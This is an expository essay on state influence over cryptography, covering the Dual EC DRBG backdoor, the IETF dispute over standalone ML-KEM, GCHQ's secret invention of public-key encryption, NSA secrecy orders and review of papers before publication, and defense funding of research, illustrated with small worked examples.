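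The trick also works with powers and remainders, which are easier to follow by hand. Suppose Q is 5, d is 3, and we keep only remainders after dividing by 23. Then P is 5^3 = 125, which leaves 10. If the state is 4, the output is 5^4 = 625, which leaves 4, and the next state is 10^4 = 10,000, which leaves 18. The attacker sees only the output, 4, but can raise it to the power d to get 4^3 = 64, which leaves 18, the next state.

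Dual EC was an odd choice even without this problem. It was about a thousand times slower than the other methods in the standard, and its output was slightly biased because the generator drops too few bits. Kristian Gjøsteen, and separately Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, had shown this bias before NIST published the final version. In a patent application filed in 2005, two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had also described how someone who knew the relation between the points could predict the generator's output.

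In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the attack in a short talk at the main American cryptography conference. They had generated their own pair of points, so they knew d, and found that about 32 bytes of output were enough to recover the state. They argued that nobody could tell whether whoever had chosen Q also knew d, but said explicitly that they weren't claiming NIST had planted a backdoor. They suggested dropping more bits and letting each user generate a fresh Q.

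NIST left Dual EC in the standard. An appendix let users create their own points, which was safer, but the developers of the OpenSSL encryption library discovered that products had to use the official points to be certified for federal use. Vendors that wanted government customers therefore couldn't use the safer option.

In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One described a program, budgeted at about $250 million a year, to influence the designs of commercial products and the standards for public-key technologies. The *Times* connected the agency's internal memos to the flaw that Shumow and Ferguson had described, and quoted one that described the NSA as eventually becoming the standard's "sole editor". Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. It removed the generator from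 its draft revision in April 2014 and published the final revision without it in 2015.

Nobody outside the NSA has produced d, the secret number that would let its holder predict Dual EC's output, so the proof of a back door is incomplete. The circumstantial evidence is strong, though. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project where the constant Q came from. According to emails that NIST later released, the colleague answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating it openly and didn't want the matter discussed. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. In 2015 the NSA's director of research, Michael Wertheimer, called the agency's failure to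 drop its support for Dual EC after 2007 "regrettable", without saying whether the agency had d.

If the NSA did hold d, Dual EC was a much more selective weakness than the 56-bit key, because anybody with enough money could search the keys of DES, but only someone who knew d could predict Dual EC's output. That selectivity turned out to be fragile. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Outside researchers established that Juniper had been using Dual EC with its own Q, which an intruder had replaced in 2012. Whoever made the change could have read traffic that the firewalls were protecting. The intruder didn't need to find the NSA's d, because anyone who can replace Q can choose one for which they know the corresponding d.

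### A requirement from one large customer

The current dispute concerns TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. TLS has long relied on elliptic curves to agree on keys, and a large enough quantum computer could break them. An opponent can record traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists, so the curves need to be replaced before then. NIST chose ML-KEM as the replacement and standardized it in August 2024 after a public competition lasting several years. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST's transition plan, completed in October 2026, deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030.

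Most sites that have made the change use a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768. The two computers run an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange and derive the session key from both results, so an attacker has to break both exchanges. In 2025 and 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that maintains TLS, argued about whether to publish instructions for using ML-KEM alone.

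Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who designed the elliptic-curve half of that hybrid, led the opposition. In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026), he accuses the NSA of "trying to buy IETF endorsement of weakened cryptography". Part of the case is that the elliptic curve adds little data. An ML-KEM-768 exchange sends 1,184 bytes one way and 1,088 the other, and the elliptic curve adds 32 bytes in each direction, an increase of less than 3 percent.

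Google and Cloudflare once tested a hybrid of elliptic-curve cryptography and a newer, post-quantum method called SIKE on real connections. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, and only the elliptic-curve half kept the recorded traffic safe. In a 2026 message to the working group, Bernstein argued that even if ML-KEM's mathematics holds, programmers will make mistakes in new code, and the older layer limits the harm.

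Advocates of publication replied that the document would not tell anyone to use ML-KEM alone. The argument spread to an independent cryptography mailing list, where *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Lee, 2026) urged readers to oppose the draft. Dukhovni (2026) answered that the draft was informational and marked its option as not recommended, while the hybrid was on the standards track and marked as recommended. OpenSSL already supported both and enabled only the hybrid by default. Dukhovni argued that refusing to publish would only delay the standalone option a little. Salz (2026) added that the IETF's job is to explain how to do a thing for people who want to do it, not to pick only the best method.

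Those people included the NSA, which decides what encryption US national security systems may use. An NSA employee told the group that the agency was looking for products supporting standalone ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version. A Cisco engineer wrote that Cisco would build what its customers were willing to buy. Opponents disputed that any rule required standalone ML-KEM, since the NSA's guidance says that protocol standards may allow or require hybrids. The French and German security agencies, which face the same quantum threat, recommend hybrids.

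The way NIST arrived at ML-KEM makes a repeat of Dual EC unlikely, and a requirement for military systems isn't evidence of a plot. ML-KEM has no fixed constant that could serve as a backdoor the way Q could, because each user's key has its own large table of numbers, generated from a random seed. Hundreds of outside researchers have also studied the design. DES is the more worrying precedent, because the agency knew about an attack on it 16 years before the attack appeared in the open literature. A hybrid would protect users even if the agency knew of an unpublished attack on ML-KEM, which is the best reason for adding the 64 bytes.

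The working group's chairs adopted the draft in April 2025 over seven objections, and Bernstein appealed more than once, according to the reply from the IESG (2025), the IETF's steering group. In December 2025 the chairs found no consensus to publish. They tried again in February 2026, and by Bernstein's count 22 people opposed publication and 21 supported it.

A third call opened on June 24. In the IETF's *WG Last Call* (2026), the chairs asked whether the group should publish a standalone specification at all and said they would drop the draft without rough consensus. An NSA employee who had never written to the list before sent a message of support, and Bernstein's side recruited newcomers of its own. Meanwhile, the moderators were holding Bernstein's messages for approval. Lee described this as a gag, while another participant in that thread said it resulted from repeated refusals to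 follow the list's rules.

On July 19 Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, declared rough consensus to publish the draft. Ivezic's *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who were already participating or had shown expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had arrived at this, and Salowey declined to release further analysis. On July 30 the IESG, the steering group that makes the final decision, opened the draft to comments from the whole IETF until August 13 (*Last Call*, 2026). The IETF had already approved a similar proposal for standalone post-quantum signatures as an informational document (*Document Action*). Less is at stake with signatures, because a forger who breaks a signature method in 2040 can't go back and impersonate somebody in 2026, whereas someone who breaks an encryption method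 can read messages recorded years earlier.

Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the group's answer was defensible but its way of counting was not, and that seems fair. Nobody has to use the option, but purchasing officers tend to check only that a specification exists.

### What cryptographers studied next

Schneier argues in *The Legacy of DES* that the publication of DES created the modern academic discipline of cryptography, because it gave researchers a real cipher to attack and a reason to distrust it. The NSA had hoped that a single standard would leave it with fewer ciphers to worry about. Instead, a generation of people outside the agency learned how to build and break ciphers.

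Much of their work went into S-boxes. After Biham and Shamir published, designers could state openly what IBM had kept secret, and they improved on it. In 1993 Kaisa Nyberg, a Finnish mathematician, showed how to build tables that spread differences almost as evenly as possible. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, used one of these constructions in the cipher that replaced DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. NIST chose it in an open competition and adopted it in 2001. An attacker's best guess about how a difference passes through one of its S-boxes is right one time in 64, compared with one in four for DES. Any pattern of differences must also pass through at least 25 S-boxes in every four rounds, so its chance is at most (1/64)^25, or one in 2^150. Daemen and Rijmen published this reasoning with the cipher, whereas the public had waited 17 years for an explanation of the DES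 tables.

After 2013, Dual EC led many more researchers to study cryptography in which the designer is the attacker. Adam Young and Moti Yung had founded the subject in 1996, partly in response to an earlier NSA design. In 2014 Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway showed how a government could replace encryption software with a version that leaks keys undetectably, and what kinds of encryption make this impossible. A year later Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues proved that a generator with a backdoor like Dual EC's is equivalent to a form of public-key encryption, which makes precise the 2004 remark about Q being somebody's public key. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues tested real TLS software after substituting points for which they knew d, and recovered the keys of one RSA Security product in seconds. The July 2026 draft on ML-KEM cites their study in a new warning about random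 numbers.

Experts have spent a lot of time on procedural appeals in the ML-KEM dispute. The dispute also involves formal methods. Nadim Kobeissi, one of the opponents, modeled TLS in ProVerif, an automatic protocol checker, and found that a hybrid connection stays secure if either of its two halves fails. Kobeissi cited this as a reason not to publish the standalone version. The chairs cited the same model in support of holding the third call, and the draft mentions the result. ProVerif treats each encryption method as a sealed unit that either holds or fails, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely ML-KEM is to fail.

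## Secret discoveries, secrecy orders and the review of papers before publication

IBM's engineers kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis because the NSA asked them to. Cryptographers who work for a government cannot choose whether to publish. In the early 1970s three employees of Britain's GCHQ discovered public-key encryption and could not tell anyone outside the intelligence world. Researchers in California and Massachusetts soon found the same methods and published them. The NSA then tried to use patent law, grant conditions and finally non-binding requests to control what outsiders published.

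### Encryption without a shared secret

James Ellis worked in the branch of GCHQ that protected British communications. In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to deliver and guard the vast quantities of keys that their cipher machines used. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* (1987) that everyone thought it obvious that two people could not communicate securely unless they already shared a secret.

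Then Ellis came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report with a strange proposal for private phone calls. The listener would feed random noise into the line while the other person spoke. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the listener knew exactly what noise had gone in and could subtract it. The scheme was impractical, but it let the recipient hide the message without sharing a key with the speaker. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within minutes he proved that in principle it could.

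The proof uses three look-up tables, and the eavesdropper may have copies of all three. Suppose the recipient picks a private number, 4. The first table turns 4 into 7, and the recipient sends the 7. The sender, whose message is 2, looks in row 7, column 2 of the second table, finds a 5 and sends that. The recipient looks in row 4, column 5 of the third table and finds 2. The third table is filled in so that the recipient always recovers the message.

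The eavesdropper has seen 7 and 5, and needs the 4. With tables this small, finding it takes only a moment. But in the full version of the proof, *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) gives the first table 2^100 entries. If they are in random order, a machine that checked a billion entries a second would need about 40 trillion years to read them all.

Nobody could build such tables, so GCHQ needed formulas that behaved like them. Its chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but could not see how to do it, and several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful.

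Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after leaving a doctorate in number theory. A mentor described Ellis's problem to him as a mathematical puzzle, and Cocks solved it at home that evening. In Chalkdust's interview *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he said it helped that he hadn't realized how many people had already failed.

His method, set out in about a page in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), is essentially RSA. The receiver picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and sends only their product, 33. The sender raises the message to the power 33, divides by 33 and sends the remainder. For the message 4, the remainder is 31.

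The receiver decodes 31 with each prime in turn. Because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11 − 1, the receiver raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 11, which leaves 4. Because 11 × 1 leaves 1 when divided by 3 − 1, the exponent for the other prime is 1, so the receiver divides 31 by 3, which leaves 1. The message is 4, the only number below 33 that leaves 4 when divided by 11 and 1 when divided by 3. The main difference in RSA is that the receiver can choose a smaller exponent for encryption, which makes it quicker.

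Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, found two more methods. The first, in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974), resembles sending a padlocked box back and forth. The sender locks the box, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second.

The other method is now named after Diffie and Hellman. Both sides know two public numbers, say 5 and 23. One side secretly picks 4, computes 5^4 and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is also 4. The other secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5^3, which is 10. The first side raises 10 to the power 4, the second raises 4 to the power 3, and both get a remainder of 18. An eavesdropper who has seen only the public numbers and the two remainders sent can't find the 18 if the numbers are big enough.

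| Idea | Inside GCHQ | In open print |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, first half of 1976 |
| A method using the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key by raising numbers to powers | Williamson, autumn 1974, written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

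### Why GCHQ left it unused

Cost was one reason. *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key, enough to encrypt some 320 characters of teleprinter text. Special hardware could have reached telegraph speed. But the method was meant to save money on delivering keys, and Cocks still thinks GCHQ was right to conclude that the hardware would have cost too much.

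GCHQ also worried about impostors. An enemy who controlled the line between London and a ship could send London a public key and pretend it came from the ship, decode London's reply with the matching private key, and pass the message on encrypted with the ship's real key. Neither side would notice. At the end of 1977 Ellis found that many colleagues feared this might make the method unusable.

The third reason was Williamson's own doubt. In 1976 he apologized for writing up the second method so late, explaining that "I have come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption." He had no proof that the method was hard to break, and he lacked the background to follow the new research on how much computation a problem requires. Campbell argued in the 1999 article *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that, unlike Williamson, an academic at the same point could have asked the best specialists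 anywhere.

The NSA, which heard about the idea from the British, had the same doubt. In a second volume of lectures for new staff, dated 1981, Boak explained that the security of such systems rested on old puzzles like factoring, which few people had had any reason to work on. The NSA had not made an all-out effort on factoring either, so it couldn't tell whether the problem was hard or merely neglected. Keeping the idea secret meant that nobody else had a reason to find out. Boak did see a possible use for public-key methods in short messages that would supply ordinary keys to small groups of users. Web browsers now use public-key methods in nearly this way billions of times a day, to set up keys with sites they have no prior arrangement with.

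Cost is probably enough to explain GCHQ's decision not to use the method in the 1970s, because researchers outside government did not build even experimental hardware until about 1980, and commercial products followed from about 1985. GCHQ also had no way to learn whether the method was sound, and its doubts about that matter more for what happened next.

### What outsiders did with the same idea

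Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures along with public-key encryption. With the RSA numbers from earlier, where the public key is 33 and 3 and the private exponent is 7, the owner can sign the number 4 by raising it to the seventh power and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. Anyone can check the signature by raising 16 to the third power and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Only someone who knows the private exponent could have produced the signature. If a trusted office signs each user's public key in this way, the enemy on the line to the ship can no longer substitute a false one. According to Cocks's slides, Ellis learned from Diffie and Hellman's first paper how to solve the problem that had been troubling GCHQ.

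Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British never understood what they had discovered. He reasons that armies distribute keys down a chain of command and rarely need to talk to strangers, so the British did not think of uses that seemed obvious to civilians. He is right that they missed signatures, but wrong that they missed the use for delivering keys, since that was the problem Ellis set out to solve.

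Outsiders also found out which ideas were bad. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published an encryption system based on the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. The receiver starts with an easy list, such as 2, 3, 7 and 14, in which each number exceeds the sum of those before it. The receiver then multiplies each number by 10, keeps the remainder after dividing by 27, and publishes the resulting list, 20, 3, 16 and 5, which looks random. To send the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, the sender adds the first, third and fourth published numbers and sends 41.

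The receiver multiplies 41 by 19 to undo the multiplication by 10, then divides by 27 and keeps the remainder, 23. The only numbers on the easy list that add up to 23 are 14, 7 and 2, which gives the digits 1, 0, 1, 1. An eavesdropper has to find which numbers on the random-looking list add up to 41, and for long lists that problem is very hard in general. But in 1982 Adi Shamir showed how to recover the hidden multiplier from the published list, which broke the system without solving the hard problem. Ellis acknowledged that GCHQ had not thought of this family of systems. If it had, its small staff would have had to find the flaw themselves.

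Williamson's worry about proof was also answered in 1984, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a system and proved that breaking it would be as hard as a well-known problem in number theory, telling squares from non-squares modulo the product of two secret primes. Such proofs became a normal part of the subject. They don't show that the underlying problem is hard, but researchers know from them exactly which problem to attack.

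Even the military learned of some applications from the open literature. Campbell reports that an American designer of equipment for monitoring nuclear tests first heard of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986 RSA was running in monitoring boxes buried around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The NSA later used RSA to exchange keys in its secure telephone, the STU-III.

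### Secret until 1997

Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* reports that in October 1976 Andrew Arenth, an NSA official, concluded in a memo on Diffie and Hellman's work that non-secret encryption was "a SECRET no longer". The idea was public, but the NSA still classified its own work on it in 1981. Ellis defended this kind of secrecy as a professional custom, arguing that most scientists gain by publishing but that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it.

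The story leaked anyway when Admiral Inman, the NSA's director, claimed in a speech that the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody has produced evidence for an American discovery, and Boak credits a British colleague in his classified lecture, so Inman was probably describing GCHQ's work. The speech alerted Diffie, who tracked Ellis down in Cheltenham in 1982. Diffie asked him in a pub how he had come to invent the method, and Ellis replied, "that is what you did."

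According to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, GCHQ was about to go public in 1987 but dropped the plan after a retired British intelligence officer published the embarrassing memoir *Spycatcher*. GCHQ released the papers in December 1997 because Cocks was due to speak at a conference and would have faced awkward questions. Ellis had died a few weeks earlier.

Historians complained that GCHQ had released only retyped versions of the papers, which it might have improved. In March 2016 GCHQ's director gave a speech at MIT and published scans of two of Ellis's 1970 papers, according to The Register's *GCHQ* (2016). Only one of them could be compared with the earlier release, and it matched apart from formatting and copying errors.

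Publishing Cocks's note in 1973 would have made RSA public three and a half years sooner. Commercial use might not have come much sooner, because computers were too slow, but researchers could have started earlier on the attacks and proofs of the 1980s.

### The Meyer letter

The US government had no such control over people who had never worked for it. In Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*, Diffie and Hellman recall that colleagues advised them not to work on cryptography because the government dominated it. When Diffie visited IBM in 1974, Alan Konheim said that a secrecy order prevented him from saying much. He suggested that Diffie look up Hellman, to whom he hadn't been able to say anything either.

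In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. Meyer warned that articles on encryption fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules on exporting weapons, and that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution. He gave only a home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

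The argument had some basis in the regulations, which covered "technical data" about listed weapons as well as the weapons themselves, and cryptographic equipment was on the list. If foreigners attended a talk, the speaker had arguably exported what they heard.

Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, advised Hellman that publishing was legal and that a prosecution might not survive a First Amendment challenge. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's magazine, Schwartz also told Hellman informally that the university would defend him but couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him. Schwartz advised against letting two graduate students, Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own work, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. On October 10 they stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks, and the government did nothing.

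A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, and Inman cited this finding when he denied that the agency had tried to suppress research. But Meyer had been promoting the same idea inside the NSA, where officials were considering it along with other ways to prevent the publication of cryptography research.

### Two secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a firmer legal basis for secrecy. It lets the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application, even if the government didn't pay for the work. In October 1977, George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied through a university foundation for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later he received an order that threatened a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the invention to anyone but federal agents.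 Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, adds that the office gave no reason or end date and didn't indicate how to appeal.

Three engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler also received a secrecy order. Both groups protested publicly. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978, after about two months, and the Seattle order in October.

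The NSA itself had been divided over the scrambler. Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal history in which neither the agency's research directorate nor its communications security directorate thought the invention should be classified. The history appeared in a classified NSA journal in 1996. Schneier (2021), under the same title, reports that it came out after a Freedom of Information Act request that took more than eleven years.

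Boak was blunter in 1981, telling trainees that officials who classify things were quite capable of claiming irreparable harm where there was little or none. His example was the NSA's past insistence on patent secrecy "for trivial devices". A Commerce Department study, *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), recommended that the government issue secrecy orders only when it had shown that the danger outweighed the benefits, and that it help inventors revise their applications to avoid an order.

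### The NSA and the National Science Foundation

The NSA also tried to work through the agencies that funded research. In 1975 a researcher with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked whether the NSA alone had the legal right to fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for such a right. In the spring of 1977 two NSA officials, including Boak, visited the foundation. The NSF agreed to send them proposals on cryptography for comment but said it would disregard any negative recommendation that came without reasons.

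Before this arrangement began, the NSA had reviewed Rivest's application to the NSF for the project that produced RSA and raised no objection. According to an NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the application's wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

In July and August 1980 Inman, the NSA's director, wrote to the NSF that new proposals from Adleman and Rivest would probably lead to results that could seriously harm national security if published. He suggested that both researchers contact the NSA about funding instead. Adleman refused because he feared that his work would be classified. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), it took a decision at the White House level to settle that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography.

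Adleman got an NSF grant in December 1980. Under a new condition, he had to tell the foundation at once about any results that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while it reviewed them. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected that this conflicted with its policy and was unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the foundation agreed on different wording, and Rivest received a grant in September 1981, 13 months after Inman's letter.

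The condition also left the first judgment to the researcher, who had no clearance and so couldn't know what the NSA already knew. A presidential order of April 1982 made this the general rule for people with government grants. To comply, Rivest would have had to guess which of his theorems might cause problems for the NSA, without being told what it was worried about.

### What the NSA feared

The agency's own documents give two main reasons for concern. Boak thought that first-rate American mathematicians who published on how to break codes would probably teach foreign governments to improve theirs. He thought it less likely, but possible, that the mathematicians would discover an attack on a cipher the United States was using. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, wrote in the agency's technical journal in 1979 that the "surest hardship" would be the education of the world at large.

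Wallerstein adds that in the early 1980s the government still used some machines from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. If an outsider published an attack, the agency might have to replace machines years earlier than planned.

These concerns were reasonable for an agency that reads foreign messages, but the case for openness rested on the needs of people the agency did not serve. Hellman argued in 1977 that businesses and private citizens were about to depend on computers, and that weak commercial encryption would endanger national security. Inman thought only governments and drug dealers bought encryption products. He went to California to find out why professors cared about them, and heard the same argument from others.

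Inman later accepted much of this view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners had adopted strong encryption more slowly than the agency expected, so the damage was smaller than he had feared. He said that with hindsight he would have asked how soon good systems could protect American companies. This is his recollection, and the intelligence needed to check it is still secret.

### Review by invitation

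An NSA panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers and companies to cooperate. He first sought a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen using public sources. The proposal had no support in Congress or the Carter administration. Boak explained to trainees that the public did not see cryptography as a comparable danger.

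That left the NSA to rely on persuasion. In 1980, at its request, the American Council on Education set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered making prepublication review compulsory but rejected the idea, partly because its members had not sought security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed.

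It recommended that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the advice.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic mathematics from knowledge useful for real systems, that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the report as proof that controls were necessary.

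By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome, but doesn't say what the papers contained or what changed. The field was producing fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. But authors chose whether to submit, and those who expected an objection had the least reason to do so, so the rate of two in 46 can't be applied to papers the agency never saw. For the same reason, the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get past the system.

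There seems to be no later public count. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that the procedure appeared to have had no lasting chilling effect on research. Inman remembered it lasting about a decade before it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Both accounts could be right if the rules formally remained in effect after most authors had stopped following them.

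### An identification scheme, a leaked cipher and a lawsuit

The government also kept using its stronger powers. In 1986 Amos Fiat, Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity using a secret number without revealing it. Suppose the secret is 5, and the public number is the remainder when 5 × 5 is divided by 33, which is 25. The person being checked picks a random number, say 2, and sends its square, 4. The checker then asks for either the random number or the remainder when 2 × 5 is divided by 33, which is 10.

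The checker can verify either answer. In the second, 10 × 10 and 4 × 25 both equal 100, so they leave the same remainder. An impostor can prepare for only one of the two questions, so they have an even chance of passing each round. The chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million, and the checker still hasn't learned the secret by the end.

In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a patent application at the Army's request. The office told the inventors to warn every American who had heard about the work. The inventors were not American and had already presented the work at conferences in several countries. After protests, the government withdrew the order within days.

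In 1989 Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, wrote a paper on Khufu, a cipher designed to run fast in software. Xerox submitted the paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But somebody who had a copy for review passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the cipher at a conference the following year.

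Export controls lasted longer. In 1996 most encryption with keys longer than 40 bits was still on the munitions list. There are 65,536 (2^16) times fewer 40-bit keys than DES keys, so the machine that took 4.5 days to find a DES key in 1998 could have found a 40-bit key in about six seconds. Many American companies did not want to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one to everybody.

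Daniel Bernstein challenged these rules as a graduate student at Berkeley. The rules allowed people to export hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint, but not ciphers, and he had written a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into a cipher. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, officials told him he needed an arms export license. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it, and in 1999 a panel of the appeals court agreed. The court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules on published code in January 2000, before the court ruled again. Bernstein could then publish, but the appeals court left no binding decision on whether the government may require a license for such code.

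### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

Wallerstein's account was an appendix to a 1982 report by the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy concluded that seeking security through secrecy would weaken American science and, eventually, American security. In September 1985 President Reagan adopted much of that reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189, which defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The directive makes classification the means of controlling such research when it is federally funded. Agencies should not restrict the publication of unclassified work of this kind, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

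That exception leaves the Invention Secrecy Act and the export laws in force. The directive also does not cover requests that a researcher or company accepts voluntarily, as Xerox did. It is presidential policy rather than law, so a president can replace it without Congress's approval. Later administrations have kept it. The White House reaffirmed it in 2001, and the Defense Department told its offices to follow it in 2010. The directive is the main reason universities can normally publish category 6.1 research.

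### Work that left no trace

Nearly all the known attempts to keep outsiders' work secret failed within days or months, but they are mostly known because somebody protested or leaked a paper. Davida's university backed him, and the Seattle engineers went to the press. Without the leak, Xerox's agreement to withhold Khufu might have stayed private. Companies that depend on government contracts have strong reasons to comply quietly, so the known cases probably understate how often companies did so.

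Nobody can count the projects that researchers avoided. Walling and colleagues expected the policies of 1981 to discourage people from exploring ideas related to cryptography, and Diffie and Hellman's colleagues had advised caution. Hellman asked the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff wouldn't tell him, so anyone who wanted to stay out of trouble had to avoid the whole field. Still, the MIT researchers received 7,000 requests for their report on RSA, and by 1981 more than two dozen firms were selling encryption equipment. Interest clearly survived the controversy, but the field's overall growth doesn't show whether people avoided codebreaking, the subject that worried the NSA most.

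The GCHQ papers allow a better estimate of how long secrecy inside an agency delayed public knowledge, because outsiders later made the same discoveries. Cocks was about three and a half years ahead of them and Ellis about six, while IBM and the NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis for 16 years before it appeared in print. These cases include only discoveries that outsiders matched and insiders were eventually allowed to discuss. Any discovery that nobody outside has matched is missing, so the true average delay is probably longer.

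## Research grants and the topics cryptographers chose

Secrecy orders and requests for review reached only some cryptographers, but most academic cryptographers in the United States need grants, so a sponsor can influence them without forbidding anything. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, argued that defense money had helped turn the field away from protecting ordinary people against mass surveillance. He supported this with a count of funding sources.

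### Counting acknowledgments

Rogaway went through the proceedings of CRYPTO, the field's main American conference, by hand. Among papers whose authors acknowledged outside funding from an American source, the share acknowledging a defense sponsor was below 15 percent for 2000 to 2010. It rose to 25 percent in 2011 and 65 percent for 2012 to 2015.

Rogaway's denominator leaves out every paper without an American grant, including most work by foreign authors. If a conference has 100 papers, 40 of them have American grants, and 26 of those mention defense money, the share is 65 percent, although only 26 percent of all the papers had a defense sponsor. The count also ignores the size of each grant. Rogaway quotes one paper whose acknowledgments list the NSF, a DARPA program, the Air Force, the Navy, the intelligence agencies' research arm (IARPA) and Samsung. It counts the same as a paper that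 the Pentagon paid for entirely. Rogaway counted IARPA as a defense sponsor, though it is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

The count shows how often defense sponsors helped fund American-funded work, but Rogaway could find no statistics on their share of the money. Still, he applied the same rule to every year, so the rule itself would not explain a jump from under 15 percent to 65 percent. A more likely cause is that DARPA began running large cryptography programs, each of which paid many research groups at once. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for the years since 2015.

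### Computing on encrypted data

The DARPA program in that acknowledgment was PROCEED, short for Programming Computation on Encrypted Data. A company can encrypt the files it stores with a cloud provider, but normally somebody has to decrypt them before a computer can process them. With fully homomorphic encryption, the provider computes directly on the encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the company can read.

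In a toy version, the owner's secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit, the owner adds a small number to any multiple of 101, using an odd number for a 1 and an even number for a 0. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. For example, 7 × 101 + 5 = 712 and 5 × 101 + 7 = 512 are both encryptions of 1.

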